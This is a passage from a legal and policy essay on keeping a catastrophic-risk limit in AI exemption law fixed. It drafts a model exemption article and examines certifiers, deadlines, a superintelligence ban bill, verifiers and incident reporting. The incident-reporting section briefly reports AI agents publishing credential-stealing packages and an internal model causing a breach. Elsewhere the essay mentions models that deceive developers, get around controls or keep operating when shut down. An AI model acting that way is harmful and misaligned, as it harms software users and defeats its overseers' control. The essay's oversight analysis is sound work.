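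### Values that people say are not for sale

Psychologists have studied whether people who call something non-negotiable actually refuse to trade it. In this research, a value is sacred if a person won't trade it for any amount of money or other ordinary goods, and pseudo-sacred if the person claims they won't but will under some conditions.

Some values pass this test. *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) reports surveys of 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Participants saw hypothetical peace deals that required giving up something many of them held sacred, such as land or the right of return. Some saw only this compromise, some saw it with a large material benefit added, and some saw it with the other side also giving up a sacred claim. Among people who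 held the value sacred, the material benefit increased anger and support for violence, while the other side's symbolic concession reduced both.

People give up other values more easily. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, found that people who had said they would never accept a certain harm often changed their minds after thinking of counterexamples. They were also willing to accept the harm when its probability and size were small enough compared with the benefit. This matters for a catastrophic-harm floor because the floor concerns low-probability harms, such as those with a 1 in 100,000 chance. People may sincerely say that no profit justifies a massacre and still accept a tiny chance of one in return for cheaper medicine.

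Whether negotiators stand on principle also depends on their alternatives to a deal. In *The Reality and Myth of Sacred Issues in Negotiations*, Tenbrunsel, Wade-Benzoni and colleagues (2009) varied how good each side's alternatives were in a negotiation experiment. When the alternatives were good, people who treated an issue as sacred reached fewer agreements and had worse joint outcomes. When the alternatives were poor, treating an issue as sacred made much less difference.

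These studies are either surveys about imagined deals or exercises whose participants had little at stake, so we can't use them to predict what a legislature will do. But the last result fits the American cases. New York's sponsors gave up their ban when the alternative might have been a veto, and Trahan insisted on protecting stronger state laws once her party had won the House.

Public opinion is weak protection for a floor. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a survey in which 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. But few of them are likely to notice if a committee removes one sentence about unreasonable risk and keeps the rest of the bill.

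Making a floor feel sacred also risks leading officials to hide trade-offs. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) asked people to judge a hospital director who had to choose between spending a million dollars to save a boy's life and spending it on other hospital needs. People thought badly of a director who deliberated for a long time, even if he saved the boy. An official who expects that reaction will avoid being seen to weigh lives against money. An official who has to make the trade-off anyway can hide it most easily in a definition or a risk estimate.

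### Which floors held

The torture ban has held best as a legal rule. The European court has upheld it consistently since *Chahal v. United Kingdom* in 1996, despite terrorist attacks and appeals from powerful governments. Three features probably account for this. An outside court applies the ban, so a government can't excuse itself. The court considers one risk to one person, without weighing the benefits of deportation. And a government can't easily remove the ban without leaving the Convention, which would harm it much more than losing one deportation case. Even so, these features did not make Italy comply in 2008.

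Governors who could refuse to sign stopped the bans on unreasonable risk in California and New York before they took effect. Anthropic's pledge lasted until February 2026, and only Anthropic could enforce it. Europe's facial recognition ban is still called a ban and keeps some strict conditions, but it is no longer absolute. The FRONTIER Act had no floor.

Whether a floor stays fixed seems to depend more on who can change it, and what they would lose by doing so, than on how precisely it is worded. The landmine treaty is far more precise than "inhuman or degrading treatment", yet five countries left it in a single winter. The consequences of leaving weren't serious enough to deter a country afraid of invasion.

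These cases are few and uneven, and they over-represent failures, because floors that nobody attacks don't produce open letters or court judgments. The "adequate protection" standard in nuclear law is a less contested floor. Its wording has stayed in the statute for decades although Congress could have changed it, perhaps because the industry could usually get what it wanted from the rules above the floor. Generous exemptions above the floor in an AI law might likewise reduce pressure on the floor itself.

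## Drafting clauses that protect the floor

A clause can settle who applies the floor, what happens when they are slow, and how openly anyone has to act to weaken it, but wording alone can't keep the floor in place.

*LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* (Weil, Arnold and colleagues, 2025), advice to California on frontier AI rules, lists five choices in designing an exemption process: how much evidence to require, who decides, how long an exemption lasts, whether the criteria are a formula or a set of factors, and whether the exemption takes effect automatically. The model article below is strict on catastrophic risk and leaves other matters to the Secretary, the official who weighs benefits against risks. It fits the invented case, in which a developer wants to skip a 60-day review.

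*Article 12. Exemptions from the pre-release review*

1. No exemption may add more than a 1-in-100,000 chance a year of an incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Attacks that use the same capability of one model count as one incident. No official may waive this paragraph, and it prevails over every power to waive or suspend requirements, in this Act or any other.
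2. The Secretary may consider an application only after the Safety Board has certified that the exemption meets paragraph 1. The Board must ignore the benefits of the exemption and the cost of refusing it.
3. The applicant must prove that the exemption meets paragraph 1. If the evidence is missing or ambiguous, the Board must refuse a certificate.
4. The Board has 20 days to decide and may extend this once, by 10 days. If it misses the deadline, the application fails, and the applicant may ask a court to order a decision within 15 days.
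5. An exemption takes effect only after the Board and the Secretary have published their reasons. They may put secret or dangerous facts in an annex for the legislature's intelligence committee, but they must publish every interpretation of this Article.
6. An exemption ends after one year. The Secretary may renew it only if the Board issues a new certificate on fresh evidence.
7. If a court strikes down or suspends a condition that the certificate relied on, the exemption ends.
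8. The Board must judge all applications for one project together, including those for versions of the same model, whoever makes them.
9. The Board must review its tests for paragraph 1 every year. It may change them, but no change may permit more risk.
10. The legislature may weaken this Article only by a two-thirds vote of each house, at least 90 days after the Board has published an estimate of the added risk.

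The developer's application would fail at paragraph 2, because the requested exemption would add ten times the permitted risk. The narrower exemption, which has a 20-day review and would add half the permitted risk, could go on to the Secretary. A legislature that wants an aggregate cap would add it to paragraph 1.

### Keeping other waiver powers away from the floor

An official can sometimes use a waiver power in one law to set aside a protection in another. In 2005 Congress let the Secretary of Homeland Security waive "all legal requirements" if the Secretary thought it necessary for building border barriers quickly. In 2008 Secretary Michael Chertoff used this power to set aside more than 30 laws, including the Endangered Species Act and the Safe Drinking Water Act.

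The last sentence of paragraph 1 guards against this. It covers waiver powers that already exist, but it has less effect on later ones. The Administrative Procedure Act, the general US law on how agencies make decisions, has a similar clause, under which a later statute can displace the Act only if it says so expressly. In *Dorsey v. United States* (2012), however, the Supreme Court said that Congress remains free to override an earlier law by implication. If a later waiver power were ambiguous, paragraph 1 would still give a judge a reason to read it narrowly.

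The drawback of a fixed floor is that no official can make an exception when refusing one is itself dangerous. A drafter concerned about this can write paragraph 1 to limit the net change in catastrophic risk, which is safer than letting the Secretary decide during an emergency.

### A separate certifier

Paragraph 2 stops an official who is attracted by an exemption's benefits from estimating its catastrophic risk. The Board could also require applicants to submit evidence on risk in a separate file that leaves out the benefits.

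Licensed private auditors could do the Board's work instead. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes auditors of this kind in the June draft. They can hire quickly and pay well, but if developers choose their own auditors, an auditor that often refuses certificates may lose clients.

The American AI Security Act, a House bill from November 2026, would use the National Security Agency (NSA) instead. Its main sponsor, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers, according to MeriTalk. The NSA has cleared staff and expertise in hacking, but it belongs to the Defense Department, so it would be a poor judge of the department's applications.

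Under paragraph 2, the Board only estimates whether an exemption would exceed a limit the legislature has already chosen, which answers the possible objection that unelected experts could overrule an elected government. The greater danger is probably that the government will pressure the Board. Since *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the US Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to protect agency heads from dismissal, so an American drafter can't rely on secure terms of office. A written certificate gives some protection, because even a Board that gave in would have to publish a calculation that outsiders could challenge.

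### Who has to prove it

Suppose the evidence is consistent with an added risk of anywhere between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000 a year. Under paragraph 3, the Board must refuse the certificate. If the Board had to prove danger instead, it would have to issue the certificate.

Weil and colleagues suggest the opposite burden of proof for open-source models, which they considered clearly beneficial on balance in April 2025. They would generally exempt these models and allow a restriction only if regulators showed that open-source systems materially increased a specific marginal risk, that lighter restrictions wouldn't be enough, and that the restriction was narrowly tailored. This is sensible for models that are nowhere near dangerous, but it would fail for models close to breaching the floor, because regulators might get their proof only after thousands of people had downloaded the model.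 A drafter could apply this lighter rule to weak models and paragraph 3 to any model above a capability limit.

The burden of proof is heaviest for applicants with little money. A university can't pay for months of testing, so it may be denied an exemption that a large company with a riskier project would get. The Board could run standard tests for small applicants at public expense, and an applicant would still be denied the exemption if the results were ambiguous.

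### When the reviewer runs out of time

The American AI Security Act would require developers to give the NSA access to their most powerful models before release. The agency would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, extendable once by another 30, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. MeriTalk reports that a developer would generally have to implement the NSA's recommendations before deployment, but could deploy if the government didn't finish the review in time.

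This default is useful because agencies stall. Officials may lose their careers for approving a product that causes a disaster, but few people will blame them for the benefits lost to a long delay. An agency that loses its power to decide when the deadline passes has a strong reason to finish. The default also protects developers from a government that blocks a product by never deciding. Anthropic, for example, was fighting the Defense Department in court, and a company in that position might reasonably fear an endless review by one of the department's own agencies. No general US law now requires such reviews. President Trump's executive order of June 2 set up a voluntary process and ruled out mandatory licensing, so the government would probably learn more from even an unfinished mandatory review than it does today.

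But this default has the same weakness as the SANDBOX Act's deadline, because the hardest cases take the longest to review. A developer could slow the review further by handing over confusing records near the deadline. Events unrelated to the model can also use up the time. The 2025 US government shutdown lasted 43 days, longer than the bill's basic review period, though security staff often keep working through shutdowns.

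Another bill, the Senate's S. 2938, has a stricter default. In the text on Congress.wiki, nobody may deploy an advanced AI system without complying with the bill's duties for developers, and violators must pay at least $1 million a day. The prohibition itself has no time limit.

American drug law uses both defaults. A company may start a clinical trial 30 days after notifying the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) unless the agency objects, but it may not sell a new drug until the agency approves it. A trial exposes a limited number of patients under supervision, so wrongly allowing a trial usually does less harm than wrongly allowing a sale. An exemption law can divide its decisions in a similar way. If the Board has certified that an exemption's risk is below the floor and the Secretary is slow to weigh its benefits, automatic approval might be tolerable. If the Board's certification were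 also automatic, a staff shortage at the Board would let exemptions through without a check against the floor.

Refusal by default is also less harsh for an exemption than for a general licence. A developer that fails to get the exemption can still go through the ordinary 60-day review, whereas one that fails to get a licence can't release its model at all.

Paragraph 4 takes a middle course on delay. If the Board hasn't decided by the deadline, the application fails, which gives the applicant a decision to challenge. English planning law similarly lets an applicant appeal as though the council had refused permission if the council takes too long to decide. Under paragraph 4, the court would order the Board to decide, without telling it what to decide. American environmental law has had a comparable remedy since 2023. If an agency misses its deadline for an environmental review, the project's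 sponsor can ask a court to set a new one, normally no more than 90 days away.

The three periods in paragraph 4 add up to 45 days, plus the time the court takes. They have to be short because nobody would apply to skip a 60-day review if applying took longer than the review itself. A developer can also apply before it has finished preparing the release.

Even a deadline without automatic approval can lead to mistakes. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs the FDA approved in the two months before its deadlines were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed some of the data. If the finding is right, reviewers under pressure may approve applications they would otherwise have examined for longer. A Board that can let an application fail when time runs out has a safer option than rushed approval,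 but it could abuse that option by ignoring difficult cases. Publishing how many applications fail for lack of time would make the abuse easier to spot.

### Reasons in public, facts in secret

Paragraph 5 prevents an exemption from taking effect before anyone has explained it, so a court can't later excuse a missing explanation as a harmless error.

The annex is necessary because a full public explanation could teach people how to cause a catastrophe. For example, the Board might have to describe which safeguard failed and what the model then output about making a virus. The Board can publish the estimated risk, the baseline and the general kind of evidence, and keep those details in the annex.

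Legal interpretations shouldn't be secret. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress let the government collect business records that were "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. From 2006 a secret court accepted that this covered the phone records of nearly all Americans, which the public learned only from a leak in 2013. Publishing the interpretation would have let Congress debate it without revealing any suspect. If the Board decides that "incident" excludes attacks by different gangs, people need to know that the floor has changed, even if they can't see the case that led to the decision.

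Officials tend to classify too much, so the annex will probably grow. A clause could let the legislature's committee publish parts of it. Developers will also want to keep trade secrets in the annex. Paragraph 5 covers only secret or dangerous facts, so a drafter should say whether "secret" includes commercial secrets. If it does, developers will put most of their safety evidence in the annex.

### Expiry and fresh evidence

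An exemption without an end date stays in force until someone proves that it should end. With an end date, the holder has to justify keeping it. An end date also changes which side needs a new majority. The June draft's clause displacing state AI laws would "sunset after three years", according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026), so its supporters would have needed a new majority to continue it. Under the July bill, opponents would need one to end the displacement of state laws.

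Renewal can become a formality. Congress gave the surveillance powers in Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act an expiry date, then renewed them in 2012, 2018 and 2024. Paragraph 6 therefore requires fresh evidence, which should include new tests with the latest attack methods and records of near misses. A year without a disaster isn't enough. Weil and colleagues mention the possibility of exempting a model that has been in use for months without materially contributing to a given risk. That test is reasonable for fraud, but a rare catastrophe might not happen in that time even if the model could cause one.

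Developers will object that one year is too short to recover an investment. This is somewhat convincing for a hospital system that takes two years to install, and the Board could recommend longer terms for systems that change little. It is less convincing in the invented case, where the exemption saves a 60-day wait and the developer can complete the ordinary review during the following year.

The expiry of an exemption gives no protection once a developer has published the model's weights. If people use the weights for 20 years and the added risk stays at 1 in 100,000 a year, the total added risk is about 1 in 5,000. The yearly risk could also rise as attackers learn to use the model. The Board should therefore apply paragraph 1 to every year in which people are likely to have the model, not just to the year of the exemption.

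### When a condition falls away

Courts sometimes strike down a safeguard and leave the power it was supposed to limit. An American immigration law of 1952 let the Attorney General suspend deportations, subject to a veto by either house of Congress. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Supreme Court held that the veto was unconstitutional but kept the rest of the provision, partly because the law had a clause requiring courts to preserve whatever they could. The Attorney General could therefore keep suspending deportations without the check that Congress had attached.

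The same could happen to a conditional exemption. Suppose the Board certifies an exemption because the developer must check every user's identity, and a court later rules that the checks violate privacy law. Without paragraph 7, the developer might keep the exemption but no longer have to do the checks that made it safe. The paragraph leaves developers little reason to challenge their own conditions in court.

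A rival has a reason to attack an exemption's conditions, since it could end a competitor's exemption without showing that the product is dangerous. Ending an exemption suddenly can also hurt users, such as a hospital that depends on the system. The Board can reduce both problems by approving a replacement condition in advance. If it hasn't, the law could allow a short period for users to move to an alternative, provided the exemption still meets paragraph 1 during that time.

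### One project, one application

The developer in the invented case could split its release into ten regional ones, each run by its own subsidiary and each adding a risk of 1 in 100,000. Every application would then meet the floor exactly, but the public would face the same total risk.

Paragraph 8 prevents this. The EU's Court of Justice ruled against the same trick in 2008, in a case about works on Madrid's ring road. It held that authorities can't avoid an environmental assessment by splitting one project into several.

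The hard part is deciding what counts as one project. Weil and colleagues note that rules aimed at specific risks may need to cover derivatives and distillations, which are models built from another model or trained on its outputs. Paragraph 8 covers "versions of the same model" for that reason. But if two unrelated companies build on the same free model, the Board might then judge their applications together and reject one company's safe plan because the other's is risky. The Board could let the safe applicant withdraw and reapply with a design that doesn't share the dangerous capability.

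A developer can also keep part of a project from being counted by calling it something else. In the FRONTIER Act's July text, published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, "deploy" doesn't include giving a third party access to a model primarily to develop or evaluate it. This lets outside testers do their work, but if an exemption law copied the definition, a company could give its model to a hundred "development partners" before applying for an exemption. Paragraph 1 avoids the word "deploy" and limits any risk the exemption adds.

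### A fixed limit and a changeable test

The 1-in-100,000 limit can stay the same for decades, but the tests that show whether an exemption meets it will need updating. Suppose the Board requires safeguards for any model that scores above 40% on a test of laboratory knowledge. Two years later, attackers may have software that makes a model scoring 30% just as dangerous, and the old test would let that model through. Or the questions may have leaked into training data, so that harmless models score 90% and the test blocks them.

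Weil and colleagues argue that updating may be the most important part of an AI policy, because without it a law will stop covering what its drafters intended. They point out that the final draft of California's SB 1047 had no updating mechanism except an inflation adjustment. That adjustment has some value, because a floor with a fixed dollar figure slowly becomes stricter as prices rise. At 3% inflation, $1 billion loses half its purchasing power in about 24 years.

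They identify three worries about updating: companies can't plan around unpredictable changes, agencies may extend a law far beyond its purpose, and the agency may not have the staff to update the law well. Their remedies include regular reviews, a named, competent body to make the updates, and a purpose clause that limits them. Paragraph 9 requires a yearly review, makes the Board responsible for updates, and forbids changes that permit more risk.

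That last restriction should still allow the Board to drop a test that blocks harmless models, since doing so wouldn't permit more risk. But a developer could call any relaxation harmless, and the Board might give in. The Board should therefore have to show, with the same evidence it demands from applicants, that the new test catches every danger the old one caught. This requirement will sometimes keep a bad test in use too long. The FRONTIER Act instead favors relaxation, since officials could only raise its computing threshold.

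### Making the floor harder to repeal

Legislatures can usually repeal any law they have passed, including a clause that forbids repeal. In 2011 the British Parliament passed a law that generally required the support of two-thirds of all members of the House of Commons for an early election. In September and October 2019 the government failed three times to get that majority. Parliament then passed, by simple majority, a short Act that set an election for December. Paragraph 10 would have the same weakness in any country where one legislature can't bind the next.

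The 90-day wait may be more useful than the two-thirds vote. A legislature can skip either, but to skip the wait it must vote to ignore an estimate of how much danger it is adding, and many legislators would rather not be seen doing that.

Some legal devices are harder to undo. Article 79(3) of Germany's constitution forbids amendments that affect its basic principle of human dignity, however large the majority. In California, legislators can't amend a law that voters passed by ballot measure unless the measure allows it or voters agree. Companies can use such devices too. In 2020, Uber, Lyft and other app companies spent about $200 million on a California ballot measure that exempted them from treating their drivers as employees and required a seven-eighths vote of the legislature for most amendments. If a drafter makes provisions easy to entrench, the exemption may therefore end up entrenched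 instead of the floor.

With a treaty, foreign governments will also object if a country breaks its promise. But in American courts, a later statute prevails over an earlier treaty. A treaty that nobody can leave may not help either. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights has no withdrawal clause, and when North Korea tried to leave in 1997, the United Nations took the position that it couldn't. North Korea is still a party, but its membership has done very little to protect North Koreans' rights.

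A contract can discourage a government from changing a rule by making it pay damages if it does. In the 1980s, American regulators promised favourable accounting rules to banks that took over failing savings institutions. Congress abolished those rules in 1989, and in *United States v. Winstar* (1996) the Supreme Court held the government liable for breaking its promise. Such contracts would often make a floor harder to strengthen, because the company with the contract is usually the one with the exemption, and it could demand compensation if the legislature made the floor stricter. Each exemption should therefore state that its holder has no right to payment if the law becomes stricter.

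The democratic objection to entrenching the floor is old. Thomas Jefferson argued in a 1789 letter to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living, and that every law should expire after 19 years because one generation has no right to bind another. Later legislators will also know more about AI than today's do, so an entrenched floor could preserve a mistake.

The usual reply is that some decisions take choices away from later generations, including decisions that lead to a catastrophe that kills voters. That is a good argument for a narrow kind of entrenchment, but it doesn't justify locking in a particular laboratory test or the Board's budget. The best candidate for a constitution is probably a short duty to protect the public from catastrophic risk regardless of benefit, with the numerical limit left to a statute. Judges would then have to decide what the duty required, including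 some questions the numerical limit was supposed to settle.

### Banning the most dangerous systems outright

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in September 2026, would permanently forbid the most dangerous systems instead of limiting how much risk an exemption may add. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the bill would prohibit developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing these systems, and some people who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

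The bill's second tier, for less extreme systems, would pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department would review these systems, but the ban on more extreme ones would apply without any weighing of their benefits.

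*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of September 3, lists no exceptions to the ban for research, defence or economic need. It limits the ban through definitions. The first test covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, or that can easily be modified to do so. The second covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. By September 23, the sponsors' press release, as reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, described the first test as exceeding human performance across "most domains".

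A developer could argue that a system equal to humans in most domains passes the later version and fails the earlier one. Changing a few words of a definition can therefore have as much effect as adding an exception, with less argument.

The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call reports that these include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. The weapons criterion is close to a catastrophic-harm test, but the deception criterion is much broader, since it could cover a model that bluffs in a card game. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the definition of superintelligence itself differently, saying it includes the ability to speed up AI research and to keep operating when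 a human tries to shut the system down. If lawyers and sponsors summarise the boundary in different ways, developers will probably dispute it too.

A ban must also specify whom it binds. According to the sponsors' summary, no "person or entity" may build superintelligence. In *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* (2019), the Supreme Court applied a presumption that the word "person" in a statute doesn't include the government. A drafter who wants to bind the armed forces should name them, or the definition could create a security exclusion that nobody debated.

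The strongest argument for a ban is that it covers every release. The model article limits only the risk that exemptions add, so it can't stop a dangerous AI model that has passed the ordinary review. A ban also leaves no risk estimate for the applicant to argue down. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, supported the bill, saying that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

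Daniel Castro, president of the technology think tank ITIF (2026), called banning AI advances "a profound mistake" because better systems could speed up medicine and science and lower costs. Casar replies that the bill wouldn't pause all AI and says he also hopes for medical breakthroughs. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that wants Congress to act on superintelligence, did not endorse the ban and asked for "a more measured approach".

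The bill was still in committee in early November. Representative Ro Khanna, one of its co-sponsors, reportedly plans a narrower bill on models that can improve themselves. Crowell & Moring say it would prohibit these models only until federal guardrails are in place. A temporary ban is easier to pass, but whoever certifies that the guardrails are ready can end it. That decision needs the same protections as a certificate under paragraph 2, including an independent certifier and no automatic approval when a deadline passes.

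## Supervising, revoking and penalising

A certificate describes an AI system on the day the Safety Board issues it. Afterwards the developer updates the model, attackers find new methods, and an engineer may switch off a filter that annoys customers. Someone has to monitor each exempt system until its exemption ends and know which signs mean it no longer meets the floor. The table shows how the model article divides this work, and adds an independent verifier.

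| Stage | Sign that the floor is failing | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | The developer can't show that a required safeguard works | The developer stops the exempt use and tells the Board |
| Monitoring | Test results or misuse records are worse than the certificate assumed | The verifier tells the Board |
| Incident report | A safeguard failed, even if it did no harm | The developer reports it, and the Board estimates the risk again |
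| Suspension | The evidence no longer shows that the risk is within the limit | The Board suspends its certificate |
| Revocation | The developer can't restore that evidence by a deadline | The Board withdraws the certificate, which ends the exemption |
| Penalty | The developer carried on anyway or hid evidence | The attorney general takes it to court |

### Conditions that a supervisor can check

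A condition such as "operate the model safely" is no use to a supervisor, because nobody can tell when the developer has broken it. The Board can write better conditions by basing them on the applicant's risk estimate.

Suppose the developer in the invented case gets the narrower exemption, which adds a risk of 1 in 200,000 a year. Its estimate might assume that people make 1,000 serious attempts a year to get help with a weapon, that the filter misses 1 attempt in 1,000, and that each missed attempt has a 1-in-200,000 chance of ending in catastrophe:

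1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/200,000 = 1/200,000

If the filter misses 3 attempts in 1,000, the risk rises to 3 in 200,000, above the floor of 1 in 100,000. The risk reaches the floor at 2 misses in 1,000, so the certificate should require the developer to stop at a lower miss rate. A verifier can check the rate with 10,000 automated attempts, which would produce about 10 misses at the promised rate and about 20 at the floor. The chance that a missed attempt ends in catastrophe is still a judgement, but the verifier can measure the filter's miss rate and count the attempts.

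### Renewals that became routine

Each renewal gives officials another chance to notice that the floor is failing, but they may stop looking if they renew the same exemption repeatedly. This happened at NASA before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, as described in the 1986 report of the Rogers Commission, President Reagan's inquiry into the accident.

Rubber rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets, with a second ring in each joint as a backup. In 1982 NASA concluded that it couldn't rely on the backup, and in 1983 it waived the requirement to have one. After a flight in April 1985, inspectors found that hot gas had got past the first ring in one joint and eroded the second. NASA then imposed a launch constraint, which barred further flights until engineers solved the problem or an official waived the constraint. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project,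 waived it for six flights in a row, and all six landed safely. On the next flight, on January 28, 1986, a joint failed and seven people died. The commission that investigated the accident found that senior officials responsible for the launch hadn't known about the constraint or the waivers.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little evidence that the next will be safe. He reported that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Shuttles had flown safely 24 times before the Challenger disaster. By the rule of three, those flights showed only that the chance of a loss was below about 1 in 8, so they couldn't settle the disagreement. When the programme ended in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

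The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that managers and engineers had followed NASA's procedures and gradually come to treat the damage as normal, disputing the view that managers had knowingly broken the rules. If she is right, heavier penalties wouldn't have prevented the accident. Taking the decision away from the person who needed the launch would have been more useful, and the model article does this by requiring a new certificate from the Board. A drafter could also require the Board to publish how many times it has renewed each exemption, and could forbid a third renewal while the same defect remains.

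### Verifiers and the companies that hire them

Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, the largest developers would each hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The department would have to find the verifier independent of the AI industry, and revoke its licence if that changed. But the developer would choose its verifier, and presumably pay it. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* estimates that only about five companies are large enough to need one, so a verifier that offended one client could lose a fifth of its market.

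*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with a similar arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. An AI law could copy all three changes, although rechecking a judgement about catastrophic risk is harder than measuring emissions again.

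The bill would also protect verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed. Victims could sue only for death or serious physical injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence that the verifier's wilful misconduct caused it. A company that lost $5 billion in a cyberattack couldn't sue the verifier, even over a fraudulent report. The June draft also had a liability shield, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Without some protection, few firms would take the work, since no small auditor can insure itself against a $100 billion claim. But with a shield this broad, a careless verifier's main risk is losing its licence.

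A bad assessment wouldn't necessarily stop the developer either. The developer would have 14 days to tell the verifier what it had done or planned to do in response, and the verifier would have seven more days to say whether that was enough. The developer could be fined for denying the verifier access or skipping these steps. The bill doesn't clearly require it to carry out the verifier's recommendations, although the Commerce Department's rules might. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. For an exemption with a floor, an adverse report should automatically suspend the certificate unless the Board finds within a few days that the report is wrong.

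The department would need staff to supervise the verifiers. LawAI notes that the June draft authorised $100 million a year for the federal centre that would have supervised them. The July text gives the job to a new under secretary and specifies no budget beyond registration fees.

Employees may know about a problem before any verifier does. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made Challenger's boosters, warned their managers in writing six months before the accident and argued against the launch the night before. Under the July text, any member of the public could report an AI incident confidentially, but the department would have to review only reports from developers. The bill would therefore let officials ignore employees' reports, and it wouldn't protect employees' jobs. The separate AI Whistleblower Protection Act went to a House committee in May 2025, and Broadband Breakfast reports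 that the committee hadn't taken it up for amendment and a vote by late November 2026. Keith reports that Doug Fiefia's proposal in Utah would protect employees who disclose problems.

### How incident reporting worked in 2026

OpenAI told the EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, about the Hugging Face breach. Earlier, in May, OpenAI agents had flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report that incident, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. It hasn't said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

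The wording of the law may partly explain this. The AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", but lawmakers defined the term for finished AI systems, before they added rules for the models inside them. The definition includes deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and serious harm to property. "Property" seems to mean physical objects, so a security breach that damages only data might not count. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they don't bind the courts.

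It is also unclear whether the Act covers internal models, and an unreleased model did most of the damage at Hugging Face. LawAI thinks the involvement of a second model, which OpenAI released on July 9 during the incident, was probably a more natural reason for the duty to apply. If so, the regulator might never learn of an identical attack by internal models alone.

California's SB 53 requires a developer to report stolen weights or loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. If a model deceives its developer, the developer must report it only if the deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", which the developer can easily dispute. After receiving a report, the state can't use SB 53 to demand a technical investigation. An executive order directs state officials to recommend a wider definition of a reportable incident.

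LawAI recommends that California list events that anyone can observe, such as a model getting around its developer's controls, and require a report whether or not harm follows. The FRONTIER Act's July text does this in part, because loss of control would count as an incident even without an injury. The developer would have 72 hours to report once it had good reason to believe an incident had occurred, and could owe $1 million for each day it was late. But the duty covers only frontier models. LawAI points out that public data don't show whether the internal model at Hugging Face used enough computing power to qualify as one under California's threshold, which is the same as the bill's.

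LawAI also wants developers to report near misses, but developers will report fewer of them if they expect to lose their exemption for doing so. Aviation regulators protect people who report their own mistakes from some penalties, and LawAI suggests something similar for AI. An exemption law could waive the fine for a developer that reports promptly, but it shouldn't promise that the exemption will continue, because the Board has to act on what it learns.

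### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

The bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model if the Secretary finds an "imminent catastrophic risk".

The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which would require only a preliminary determination. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger left no time. The developer could request a hearing within 10 days of receiving the order, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold one and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. A provisional order would last at most 45 days.

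The Secretary could then issue a final order with a written finding and reasons. The order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but only with a new finding based on current facts. Congress would receive a copy of every order within three days.

The developer couldn't challenge a provisional order in court until a final order had followed, except on constitutional grounds. The developer could then sue in the federal district court in Washington, which could overturn the final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful. The order would remain in force during the case unless the court suspended it.

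These limits protect developers from a Secretary who acts on weak evidence or keeps a restriction in place out of habit. But they can also leave a slow department too little time to make a restriction final. If the developer asks for a hearing on day 10 and the Secretary takes the full 30 days, only five days remain to issue the final order. The Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional one is in force, and can't issue a second provisional order without materially different facts. If the department misses the deadline, the restriction ends even though the model is as dangerous as before.

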